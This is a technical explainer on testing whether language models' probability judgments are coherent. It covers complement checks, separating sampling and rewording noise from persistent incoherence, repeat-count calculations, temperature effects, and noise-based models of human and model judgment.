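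The deadline can also be a problem, as it was with the bridge. The title asks about a landing before 2030, but the criteria accept one up to December 31, 2030, so a question that used one deadline and a negation that used the other wouldn't be exact opposites.

To screen out such pairs, the team first used GPT-4o to discard questions whose criteria were unclear or didn't fit the title, which left 242 of the more than 500 questions taken from forecasting websites. GPT-4o then wrote the title and criteria of each opposite question, and a further call rejected the pair if the second set of criteria wasn't the negation of the first. The team notes that writing matching criteria for related questions isn't straightforward, and that only the newest models of the time could do it. Since a language model also did the checking, some faulty pairs may have survived. Repeating the questions wouldn't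 expose them, because a faulty pair produces the same residual every time.

### How current models do on simple complements

A safer approach is to write questions that leave no gap. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, defined three labels for each item and stated that exactly one applied. They then asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?" In some items, the labels described whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In the rest, they described how a set of medical passages answered a research question. The 160 items, with three labels each, gave 480 pairs of questions.

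The team tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, with its reasoning switched off. They got Qwen's probabilities in two ways. In the first-token method, they compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer, before the software drew a token. In the other method, they asked Qwen to write down a probability.

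| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the residual | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average residual, with sign | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs that miss 1 by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with both answers above 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both answers below 0.5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev's average of 0.064 means little without an estimate of its noise, because even the coherent model in the 16 percent example would miss 1 by 0.056 on average. Li and colleagues sent each request to Jev twice and estimate from the differences that noise alone would produce an average miss of only 0.013. For Qwen's first-token probabilities, the estimate is 0.006. Most of the mismatch in both cases therefore remains when the same questions are repeated.

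It's less clear that the mismatch reflects contradictory judgments. Qwen's first-token answers for a statement and its negation usually add up to less than 1. For questions about the label "entailment", for example, this method gave the positive statement an average probability of 0.11 and its negation 0.42. Qwen's written answers add up to slightly more than 1 on average, so the direction of the error depends on how the researchers extract a number from the model.

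Part of the negation residual could also be noise from rewording. In a second version of the negated question, the team described the complement of each label as "either Y or Z", naming the other two labels. Jev's answers to this version differed from its answers to "not X" by 0.060 on average, almost as much as the residual itself. The study had no paraphrases of the other questions, so it could not test this explanation.

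Jev does much worse when a decision is split into steps. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, asked Jev and a small open model called Laya to classify 2,500 short texts. In one request, the models gave probabilities for broad categories, such as whether a question was about a person, a place or a number. In another, they gave probabilities for all the specific labels at once. The probabilities of the specific labels within a category should add up to the category's probability.

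Joy measured the mismatch by total variation, the share of probability that would have to move between categories for the two sets of answers to agree. For an event and its negation, this is the size of the residual. Jev's average ranged from 0.219 to 0.349 across the three datasets, and Laya's from 0.424 to 0.689.

Joy also asked for the probability of each specific label, assuming a given category was correct. Multiplying this by the category's probability gives a second estimate for every label. On a dataset of user requests with 150 possible intents, choosing the label with the highest second estimate reduced Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points but increased Laya's by 21.3 points. A developer couldn't have known from the mismatch alone which method to use.

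Factors other than incoherent beliefs can affect these figures, and Joy doesn't present them as a measure of incoherence alone. Telling a model to assume a category changes both the instructions and the list of options, so the model may interpret the task differently. Laya's software also uses the number of options to adjust how strongly its probabilities favor the top one, which could explain some of its mismatch.

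### Is GPT-5 nearly perfect on complements?

Li's team remarks that larger models may be more coherent, and cites a finding that GPT-5 is almost perfect on complements. The finding comes from *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026). They gave GPT-5 questions that 553 Americans had answered shortly before the 2020 presidential election, each time with a persona that matched one respondent's age, gender, education and state. In each session, GPT-5 estimated Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's chances of winning each of three states. Treating a Biden win as the negation of a Trump win ignores other candidates, but they had no realistic chance.

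The sum of GPT-5's answers to a question and its negation differed from 1 by 0.00004 on average, compared with 0.248 for the human respondents. GPT-5 answered in whole percentages, so its differences add up to six or seven percentage points over all 1,659 pairs.

However, GPT-5 could see its seven most recent questions and answers, so it wasn't answering in separate conversations. Imannezhad and colleagues allowed this as a rough equivalent of human working memory. The six questions about single states came first, so when GPT-5 was asked about the second candidate in a state, it could still see its answer about the first. It could have scored perfectly by subtracting that answer from 100. The team expected the number of visible questions and answers to make little difference, but didn't test other numbers.

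Other results from the same sessions are mixed on whether seeing earlier answers helped GPT-5 stay consistent. In 18.8 percent of its judgments about two states together, it broke a different rule by making a joint outcome more likely than one of its parts. By then it could almost never still see its single-state answers, which suggests that seeing them had helped, although joint outcomes are also harder to judge than complements. But the sum of its probabilities for the four possible joint outcomes in two states differed from 1 by only 0.001 on average, and those four answers may not all have been visible together. GPT-5 might do just as well in separate conversations, but this experiment can't show that it would.

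### Coherent answers that carry no information

Even a perfect score may mean little, because a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question always passes the negation check, as Paleka's team points out. Li's team gives a three-label version, in which the answer is 1/3 for any single label and 2/3 for any complement. The answers for a label and its complement then add up to 1, as do the answers for the three labels, and the answer for "either Y or Z" equals the sum of the answers for Y and Z. These answers satisfy every rule in the study, but they would be the same for any item, so they give no information about which label is correct.

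A separate check therefore has to establish that the answers depend on the facts. Li's team checked whether the label with the highest probability matched the reference label. It did in 63.8 percent of items for Jev and 56.3 percent for Qwen's first-token probabilities, whereas a forecaster who always answered 1/3 would have no highest label to compare. Imannezhad's team checked that GPT-5's answers differed between states. On average, they put Trump 84 percentage points ahead in Montana and Biden 39 points ahead in Michigan, so the near-perfect sums didn't come from answering 50 to everything.

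## How do repeated prompts separate noise from persistent incoherence?

A residual of 0.12 from a single pair of answers could come from noise, persistent incoherence or both. Asking both questions repeatedly helps separate them. Noise raises the residual on some attempts and lowers it on others, while persistent incoherence shifts it in the same direction every time, so averaging over many attempts shrinks the noise and leaves the persistent incoherence. After only a few attempts, some noise remains in the average, and a researcher has to estimate how much and subtract it.

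### Subtracting what is left of the noise

Suppose a researcher tests a model on several items, each of which is a set of complementary questions about one case. The researcher asks every item in three wordings and works out a residual for each wording. A simple model of the results is:

rᵢₖ = μᵢ + eᵢₖ

Here rᵢₖ is the residual of item i in wording k. The item's true residual, μᵢ, is the same in every wording. The noise, eᵢₖ, has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent across wordings.

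Two invented items show how the calculation works:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Item B | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 | 0.01 |

A researcher who used only the first wording would find a residual of +0.3 on both items and couldn't tell them apart.

We can estimate the noise from how much the answers to an item's three wordings differ. For item A, the squared distances from the average are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.14. Dividing by 2 gives a variance of 0.07. The divisor is one less than the number of wordings because the average is calculated from the same three numbers, and so lies a little too close to them. The same steps give a variance of 0.01 for item B. The mean of the two variances is 0.04, so the estimated standard deviation of the noise is √0.04 = 0.20.

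To estimate the persistent part, it is tempting to square each item's average and take the mean, which gives (0 + 0.09)/2 = 0.045. But this is too large, because an average of three wordings still contains a third of the noise variance. Writing the average of item i as r̄ᵢ = μᵢ + ēᵢ, where ēᵢ is the average of its three noise terms, and squaring it gives:

r̄ᵢ² = μᵢ² + 2μᵢēᵢ + ēᵢ²

The middle term averages out to zero because the noise does, and the last term averages σ²/3. The expected value of r̄ᵢ² is therefore μᵢ² + σ²/3, so the researcher has to subtract σ²/3:

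persistent residual = √( mean of r̄ᵢ² − σ²/3 )

In the example, the model's answers on the two items have a persistent residual of √(0.045 − 0.04/3) = √0.0317, or about 0.18, and noise of 0.20. Nearly all of the persistent residual comes from item B.

### Seven models and a hidden cause

Potash used this estimator in his study of the law of total probability, whose formula is:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

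Here z stands for each possible state of the hidden cause. He chose this rule because of Scientist AI, a proposal by the research organisation LawZero for a system that would learn to keep such probabilities consistent. He wanted to know whether existing models are already consistent without that training.

One of his items concerns a textile plant that may close by the end of the year. The prompt explains that careful sources are right 85 percent of the time and careless ones 55 percent, and lists how often three news sources have been right before and what each now reports about the plant. It never states whether one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful, so the model has to infer this. Five separate calls ask for the probability that the plant will close, that the Gazette is careful, that it is careless, and that the plant will close in either case. The correct answers satisfy the rule:

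0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

If a model answered the last four questions correctly but put the chance of closure at 0.35, its direct answer would be too high for its other answers. Potash measures this gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and here it is about 0.20. Near a probability of 0.5, a log-odds gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Closer to 0 or 1, the same gap is fewer percentage points, so this scale, like the arbitrage score, gives more weight to mismatches there.

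Other items involve a faulty machine, a table of battery tests, or a claim made up of several smaller claims. Some items include every number the model needs, while others use words such as "usually". All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Potash calculated each model's mean absolute residual from 90 items in one wording. He also asked a subset in three wordings, which gave 83 residuals per wording for estimating noise and persistent incoherence. He calculated the 95 percent intervals in brackets from 2,000 random resamples of the data.

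| Model | Mean residual | Noise | Persistent residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 [0.06, 0.11] | 0.16 | 0.08 [0.02, 0.13] |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 [0.07, 0.17] | 0.34 | 0.00 [0.00, 0.14] |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 [0.10, 0.21] | 0.30 | 0.27 [0.10, 0.40] |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 [0.15, 0.27] | 0.51 | 0.21 [0.00, 0.32] |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 [0.19, 0.34] | 0.50 | 0.28 [0.10, 0.40] |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 [0.20, 0.33] | 0.53 | 0.11 [0.00, 0.25] |
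| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 [0.27, 0.49] | 0.64 | 0.35 [0.15, 0.48] |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent. Their direct answers differed from the values implied by their other answers by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, and the difference between the two models wasn't significant.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash show why the subtraction matters. They have the same mean residual and nearly the same noise, so they would look equally incoherent in a test with one wording. But as the wording changes, GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero, while Gemini's scatter around other values. Potash concludes that averaging several answers would reduce most of GLM's inconsistency but leave much of Gemini's. The estimates support this conclusion, but the two intervals overlap between 0.10 and 0.25, so the models could still have the same persistent residual.

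DeepSeek V4-Pro's persistent residual is larger than its mean residual. This is possible because the two figures come from different sets of items, and the persistent residual squares each value before averaging, which gives large values more weight. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items, with a median residual of 0.013, but far from coherent on a few.

A persistent residual can come from a bias in the same direction on every item or from errors in different directions on different items. Here it was mostly the latter. Haiku's direct answers were on average 0.14 too high relative to its other answers, and Gemini's were 0.11 too low, but such biases account for at most a sixth of the squared persistent residual in every model except GLM. Subtracting a constant from a model's answers therefore wouldn't fix the problem.

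The models did well on pure calculation problems, where no model's mean residual was above 0.055. The largest residuals, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, came from claims with several parts when the prompt described the evidence in words. The models also did well on simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. Each model's median miss was at most 0.02, so a typical complement pair from any of the seven was much more coherent than the opening case's 0.62 and 0.50.

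When a model's residual was above 0.5, its direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when the residual was 0.1 or less. However, GPT had only two residuals that large, and Opus had only four. When the residual was this large, Gemini's direct answers were usually less accurate than the values implied by its other answers, while Haiku's were usually more accurate.

Longer reasoning didn't seem to improve coherence. GPT used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek about 16,900. When Potash compared the three wordings of the same item, a model's answers were neither more nor less coherent under the wording that led it to reason longer.

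### What three similar wordings can miss

Potash made only one call per wording, so what he calls rewording noise also includes sampling noise. The subtraction removes both, so this doesn't affect his estimate of the persistent residual. But the way to reduce the noise depends on its source. If GLM's noise is mostly sampling noise, sending the same prompt several times and averaging the answers would help, but if it comes from wording, the user would have to rephrase the question.

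His three wordings also differed only in their openings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Anything that pushed the answers in the same direction under all three wordings therefore counts as part of the true residual. For example, every question about the plant's chances under a known cause asked the model to suppose that it had learned the cause from a completely reliable check. If a model gave this strange announcement too much weight, its residual would persist in all three wordings, and would perhaps disappear if the question just told it to assume the cause. Potash lists this single framing among the limits of his study.

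One of his battery questions shows how a misreading can produce a residual. The question was how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if a technician used slow charging on it regardless of which production line it came from. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is exactly the share of slow-charged batteries in the table that kept their capacity. The correct answer was 0.605, which differs from that share because technicians hadn't picked batteries for slow charging at random. DeepSeek answered every other question about the item correctly, and those answers implied 0.605. It had apparently misread this question as being about the batteries that did receive slow charging. A model that made this mistake in all three wordings would appear persistently incoherent, even though its probabilities would be coherent once each was matched to the question the model had actually answered.

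Opus has an estimated persistent residual of 0.00, but its interval runs up to 0.14, above the top of GPT's interval. The data therefore don't show that Opus is more coherent than GPT, even though Potash detected persistent incoherence only in GPT. Grok's estimate of 0.21 is more than twice GPT's, but its interval includes zero because its answers were much noisier. An interval that includes zero means only that the test couldn't distinguish the residual from zero. To argue that a model is coherent, a researcher should decide beforehand how large a persistent residual would be negligible and show that the whole interval lies below that value.

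The estimates also tend to be too high when the true incoherence is near zero. If every item's true residual were zero, the subtraction would give a negative number about half the time. Since a negative number has no real square root, the estimator replaces it with zero but keeps the positive results, so the average estimate is above zero even for a perfectly coherent model. For this reason, Potash recommends relying on whether the interval excludes zero.

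Potash's intervals may also be too narrow. The 83 residuals come from only 57 items, because 26 items test two hidden causes of the same event. If a model's direct answer for the event is too high, it tends to push both residuals up, so the two aren't independent. Potash resampled the residuals individually instead of keeping those from the same item together. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) shows that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the shared passages made the standard error three times larger. The effect here should be much smaller, since each item has at most two residuals, but GPT's interval starts at only 0.02, so even a slightly wider one could include zero.

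### Averaging answers before scoring them

Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, isolated sampling noise by sending identical prompts many times to small open models that played people in a simulated network. Each prompt gave a claim, the person's current probability that it was true, and the probabilities reported by four neighbours. To make the complementary prompt, they replaced the claim (such as "the token is red") with its only alternative ("the token is blue") and changed every probability p to 1 − p. A coherent model's answers to the two prompts should add up to 1.

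They drew 80 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.2. When the prompt also contained evidence about the token, single answers from Llama-3.2-3B differed from 1 by 0.184 on average, and the averages of 80 answers differed from 1 by 0.168, so sampling noise accounted for less than a tenth of the mismatch. Averaging made no visible difference for the other models, or for Llama without the evidence. Qwen3-4B gave the same answer all 80 times when it had the evidence, so sampling could not explain its mismatch.

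These small models, run at a low temperature, probably vary less than models that reason at length. In Potash's results, the noise was larger than the persistent residual for all seven models.

Imel and Qi also explain why the order of averaging matters. Suppose a model answers both a question and its negation with either 0.2 or 0.8, each half the time. Both averages are 0.5, so they add up to 1 and are coherent. But half of the individual pairs add up to 0.4 or 1.6, so pairs miss 1 by 0.3 on average. Scoring each pair by its distance from 1 and then averaging the scores therefore gives about 0.3 however many times the model answers, while averaging the answers before scoring them gives a result that approaches zero as answers accumulate.

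Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B for the probabilities of 14 related events about a stock's next daily return, asking each question in a separate session. They ran the whole set five times for each of 100 combinations of stock and day. For each run, they calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's answers, and they averaged the five profits. The average was about 0.2 percent of the amount staked. Rounding could explain at most 0.005 percent, since the model gave its answers to four decimal places. Averaging makes the figure steadier, but the 0.2 percent still includes sampling noise because each profit was calculated from a single run's answers.

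Averaging the answers before computing the residual leaves a smaller bias. The size of a residual can't be negative, so noise left in the averages tends to raise it when the true value is near zero. With 80 repeats and a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum of a coherent model's average answers would still differ from 1 by about 0.013, which is too little to explain Llama's residual of 0.168.

### How many repeats does it take?

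A tester who wants to know whether a model's average answers to X and its negation really add up to 1 can calculate the number of repeats in advance. Suppose the model answers each question n times, and the answers to each have a standard deviation of s. The average of n answers has a variance of s²/n, and the sum of the two averages has a variance of 2s²/n. The standard error of the sum is therefore:

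SE = s√(2/n)

In a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the tester reports a mismatch if the sum differs from 1 by more than 1.96 standard errors. A coherent model would fail this test 5 percent of the time. Now suppose the true gap is d. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, d must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed quantity is less than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80 percent of the time. That makes d equal to 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives:

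n = 2 × 2.80² × s²/d² ≈ 15.7 s²/d²

Miller derives a similar formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models on a benchmark. Here, with s = 0.10 and d = 0.05, the tester needs 63 answers to each question, or 126 calls in total. Halving the gap quadruples the number of calls.

| Standard deviation of an answer | Gap of 0.12 | Gap of 0.05 | Gap of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 16 | 99 |
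| 0.10 | 11 | 63 | 393 |
| 0.20 | 44 | 252 | 1,570 |

Eleven answers to each question would usually be enough to detect the gap in the opening case if the true gap is 0.12 and the answers have a standard deviation, s, of 0.10. In practice, the tester has to estimate s from a few trial calls, and the smallest numbers in the table are too low because so few answers give a poor estimate of s.

The formula applies to one pair of questions. Li's team tested 480 pairs, and a perfectly coherent model would fail about 24 of them by chance at the 5 percent level. A study with many pairs needs a stricter threshold or an estimate that combines the pairs, as Potash's does. Combining pairs also requires fewer model calls, because a few answers per item are enough to estimate a model's average incoherence.

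### Why more repeats can't remove wording bias

The 126 calls can show that the average answers to two particular prompts don't add up to 1, but not that the same would be true if someone phrased the questions differently. Suppose a model's true residual is zero, but one phrase in the question about X raises its answer by 0.05. Every repeat contains that phrase, so the average sum settles at 1.05, and further repeats only make the tester more certain of that figure.

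Zhu (2026) argues in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that when a language model grades answers, agreement among its repeated grades for one prompt measures only sampling noise. An error that the model repeats every time it sees an item looks exactly like a property of the item.

This matters for how tests divide their calls. If a residual varies between wordings with a standard deviation of w, and between repeats of the same wording with a standard deviation of s, then the average over V wordings and R repeats of each has a variance of:

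w²/V + s²/(VR)

More repeats shrink only the second term. With w and s both at 0.10, here is what a tester could do with enough calls for 60 residuals:

| Wordings | Repeats of each | Standard error of the average residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.101 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.043 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.022 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.018 |

Averaging 60 answers to one wording is slightly less accurate than averaging one answer to each of two wordings, which would have a standard error of 0.100. If the tester only wants to know the persistent residual, using 60 wordings once each is best, so Potash's single call per wording was an efficient choice. But that design can't separate rewording noise from sampling noise. Using 30 wordings twice each can, with a small loss of accuracy.

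In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) extends this formula with terms for the choice of items, judges and temperature. He also compared ways of dividing a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Asking every question three times in the same wording led to 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error in the model's estimated score as a plan that first added more questions and then more wordings. Wording mattered little on this exam, where accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four versions, so the repeats did worse mainly because they took the place of new questions.

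Rewording helps only if all versions still ask the same question. Messing requires the task, the content, the answer format and the amount of reasoning to stay the same across versions. If one version of the phone question suggests an announcement and another suggests a sale, the difference between their answers isn't rewording noise, and averaging those answers gives the probability of neither event.

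Adding more wordings can't remove a bias that they all share. Negation could cause such a bias, since a tester may phrase the question about X in thirty ways and still put a "not" in every version of its opposite. Imel and Qi checked this by comparing "the token is blue" with "the token is not red". The explicit negation increased the mismatch for Qwen and Llama and reduced it for Gemma-3-4B, but all three models were inconsistent even without it. The mismatch was two to ten times as large as the change from paraphrasing either claim. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (2025) likewise found that contradictions between direct and reversed questions remained after two paraphrases and in five repeated runs. Noise can also create a bias if its average isn't zero, and the estimator then counts that bias as persistent incoherence.

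### Crossing wording, order and repeats

When a question lists options, a fuller design uses every wording with every order of the options and sends each combination several times. Statisticians call such a design crossed. It lets a researcher split the variation in a model's answers into parts, known as variance components:

| Comparison | Component | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt, sent again | Sampling noise | More repeats, wordings or orders |
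| Different wordings, averaged over orders | Rewording noise | More wordings |
| Different orders, averaged over wordings | Order effect | Use every order equally often |
| Order effects under different wordings | Interaction of wording and order | More wordings in every order |

The interaction between wording and option order matters when, for example, a model favours the first option in one wording and the last option in another. The two would cancel in the average, and a study that varied only one of wording and order at a time could miss both biases.

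The estimate of persistent incoherence is the average residual over all the combinations, minus the remaining noise. The components also show what kind of instability the model has. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two models that judge which of two answers, A or B, is better. Both choose A half the time overall. One is equally likely to choose either answer under every wording, while the other always chooses A under half of the wordings and always chooses B under the rest. The second judge would look perfectly stable if only a single prompt were repeated.

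Feng and colleagues measure rewording noise for such verdicts by comparing how often two separate answers agree when the wording is the same with how often they agree when each wording is picked at random. For the coin-tossing judge, both rates are 50 percent, so wording has no effect. For the other judge, the rate is 100 percent with the same wording and 50 percent with random wording, so wording accounts for all of the disagreement.

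A simpler method is to calculate how often the judge chooses A under each wording and measure how much these rates differ. But when each wording has only a few repeats, the rates differ by chance even if wording has no effect. With K wordings, two orders and R repeats, the simple estimate is too high by (K − 1)/(2KR) times the sampling component. With 24 wordings and two repeats, the excess is almost a quarter of the sampling component, so the coin-tossing judge, whose sampling component is 0.5, would appear to have a wording component of 0.12.

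Feng's team checked their correction by giving a Qwen model identical prompts labelled as different wordings. The simple estimate of the wording component was 0.041, and the corrected estimate was −0.005, close to the true value of zero. The correction also reversed a comparison of two judges. Qwen3.6 at first seemed more sensitive to wording than Gemma-3 (0.025 against 0.019), but the corrected figures were 0.005 and 0.018, so most of Qwen3.6's apparent sensitivity was sampling noise. The reversal is not quite certain, because an interval that allows for the choice of test items just includes zero.

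The same subtraction works for yes-or-no answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses five paraphrases and runs each one 100 times. Suppose the five paraphrases get "yes" in 42, 47, 50, 53 and 58 percent of trials. The variance of these rates is 0.00365. Chance alone would produce a variance of 0.5 × 0.5/100 = 0.0025, which leaves 0.00115 attributable to wording. The standard deviation due to wording is therefore about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.0 before the subtraction.

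Researchers also have to count independent wordings correctly. Combining six wordings of a prompt's opening with six of its ending produces 36 prompts, but each opening appears in six of them. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports a set of 36 prompts built this way. Analysing them as independent gave a reliability of 0.629 on a scale from 0 to 1, while accounting for the shared openings and endings gave 0.257.

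### Lower temperatures hide the noise

Asking once at a temperature of zero avoids the cost of repeats, but it can make a model's answers depend more on wording. Feng's team tested this with their crossed design, giving Qwen3.6-27B 40 items in 48 wordings and both orders, with four repeats of each combination. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the sampling component from 0.354 to 0.006 but raised the corrected wording component from 0.011 to 0.054. The simple estimate of the wording component was 0.055 at both temperatures, so it did not show the rise. Gemma4-31B showed a smaller increase, and the effect appeared again in both models on 320 new items.

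For example, suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model chooses A 60 percent of the time with one wording of a question and 40 percent of the time with another. The wording makes a small difference, and most of the variation is sampling noise. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks its more likely answer, so it chooses A every time with the first wording and never with the second. Its answers to each prompt are now repeatable, but they depend entirely on the wording.

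Miller warned in 2024 against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. He points out that doing so can turn variation that would average out over repeated prompts into variation that repetition can't remove, and that it can also shift the average answer. If a model chose A 60 percent of the time under one wording and 55 percent under another, it would choose A every time under both at temperature zero, which would suggest a certainty that its choices at the ordinary temperature don't support.

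## Can random error alone produce a one-sided mismatch?

Averaging removes noise only if errors in one direction cancel errors in the other, and they may not cancel near the ends of the probability scale. A forecaster who is certain that an event won't happen can only err upwards, because probabilities can't go below 0. Her average answer will be too high no matter how many times someone asks her, and Potash's estimator would count the excess as persistent incoherence.

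### A coherent memory, read with errors

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, used this idea to model human judgment as probability theory plus noise. In the model, a person judges the chance of rain by going through the days in memory and counting the rainy ones. Each day is stored in memory with the correct label, but the person misreads each label with a small probability d, which is the same for rainy and dry days.

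If a share P of the days were rainy, the person counts a fraction 1 − d of those and, by mistake, a fraction d of the others. The average estimate is therefore:

P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d

With d = 0.1, a true share of 0.2 produces an average estimate of 0.26, and a true share of 0.9 produces 0.82. When rain is rare, many more dry days than rainy days are misread, so the errors don't cancel. The average estimate equals the true share only when that share is 0.5.

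An event and its negation still add up to 1 on average, because the misreadings raise one estimate by as much as they lower the other:

[(1 − 2d)P + d] + [(1 − 2d)(1 − P) + d] = 1

When exactly one of three events must happen, such as rain, snow or dry weather, each estimate includes its own d, so the total is (1 − 2d) + 3d = 1 + d, or 1.1 when d is 0.1. With four such events and the same d, the total is 1.2. Splitting an event in two has a similar effect. The probabilities of "rain and wind" and "rain without wind" should add up to the probability of rain, but the estimates for the two parts include 2d in total and the estimate for rain includes only d, so the parts exceed the whole by d.

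These violations are steady, even though the labels in memory contain no contradiction. The variance of an estimate in this model is d(1 − d)/m, where m is the number of remembered days. With d = 0.1 and 10,000 days, the answers have a standard deviation of 0.003. A researcher who repeated each question would see almost no variation, but the probabilities for the three kinds of weather would still add up to 1.1.

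Psychologists already knew that people's probabilities for the parts of an event tend to add up to more than their probability for the whole. Tversky and Koehler's 1994 support theory explains this by proposing that describing an event in parts draws attention to those parts and makes them seem more likely. Costello and Watts object that this doesn't explain why people's estimates for an event and its negation add up to 1 on average, which support theory has to assume separately. If attention causes the excess, its size should depend on what each description brings to mind, whereas noise adds the same d for every extra part.

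Costello and Watts tested their model on 66 students, who estimated the chances of various kinds of weather in Ireland on a scale from 0 to 100. Each expression below would be zero for a coherent person. The model predicts that its average will be d × (number of added terms − number of subtracted terms).

| Expression | Predicted average | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | −3.9 |
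| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B) | 0 | 3.8 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) | d | 26.5 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | d | 25.4 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 2d | 48.7 |

A value of d around 25 points, as if people misread a quarter of the labels, fits all five rows fairly well but not perfectly. If we treat the 594 values behind each row as independent, −3.9 and 3.8 are each more than three standard errors from zero. Costello and Watts report an average of −0.01 for these two expressions, but they pool them, so the deviations cancel. In an earlier experiment with 83 people, the first expression averaged 0.66, which is closer to zero.

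The students also rated "A and B" as more likely than A or B alone in 46 percent of cases, a mistake that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Students with a larger estimated d made this mistake more often, with a correlation of 0.57. Noise would produce this correlation, since two estimates that vary more are more likely to end up in the wrong order.

### A few samples and a prior

Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed another explanation in 2020, the Bayesian Sampler. Someone who imagines eight days and finds no rain on any of them shouldn't conclude that rain is impossible, because eight days are too few. The Bayesian Sampler therefore combines the samples with a prior, an expectation that it holds before it sees them. In a simple version, it adds β imaginary cases in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't. If x of N samples contain the event, the answer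 is:

(x + β)/(N + 2β)

With eight samples and β = 1, this is (x + 1)/10, so eight dry days produce an answer of 0.1. Since x is NP on average, the average answer is:

N/(N + 2β) × P + β/(N + 2β)

If d = β/(N + 2β), this becomes (1 − 2d)P + d, the same formula as before. With eight samples and β = 1, d is 0.1, so the probabilities for the three kinds of weather again add up to 1.1. This time the prior alone pulls the answers towards 0.5, without any misreading.

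The spread of answers might distinguish the two explanations, even though the averages can't. In Costello and Watts's version, the variance is the same for every event. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) gives the Bayesian Sampler's variance as NP(1 − P)/(N + 2β)². In the example, the standard deviation is 0.14 when P is 0.5, 0.08 when P is 0.1, and zero when the event never happens. A graph of variance against average answer is therefore an upside-down U.

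This contrast holds only if the noisy reader goes through all of memory. If it looks at only a few days and misreads some of them, its answers also vary most in the middle of the scale. The two models still differ at the ends of the scale, where the Bayesian Sampler always gives the same answer to a question about an impossible event, while the noisy reader's answers vary.

Increasing the Bayesian Sampler's samples from eight to 98 reduces the bias from its prior from 0.1 to 0.01, but a reader who misreads a tenth of the labels has the same bias however many labels there are. Asking the Bayesian Sampler again doesn't reduce this bias, because it applies the prior afresh each time. A hundred answers, each based on eight samples, still have a bias of 0.1, while a single answer based on all 800 samples would have almost none.

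### The same pattern in language models

Zhu and Griffiths gave similar questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. The questions covered 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England in 2025 and half about politics and society, such as Greece leaving the EU. For each pair, the models estimated the probability of each event and of combinations such as "A and B" and "A and not B". The researchers then combined the answers into eight expressions like those in the table.

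All four models deviated from zero in the way people do, with larger deviations where the added terms outnumbered the subtracted ones. In each family, the larger model deviated less, but no model was fully coherent. Atkinson (2025) reports a similar trend in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, where larger and more capable models followed Bayes' theorem more closely when revising probabilities in response to evidence.

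Zhu and Griffiths also sent each prompt five times at a temperature of 1. The answers varied most when their average was in the middle of the scale, which gave the upside-down U. They favour the Bayesian Sampler as the explanation, because predicting the next word can be seen as a form of Bayesian inference. But they acknowledge that they can't qualitatively distinguish it from probability theory plus noise using their data. In their mathematical argument, they also assume that the order of the data doesn't matter, which they concede may not hold for individual tokens.

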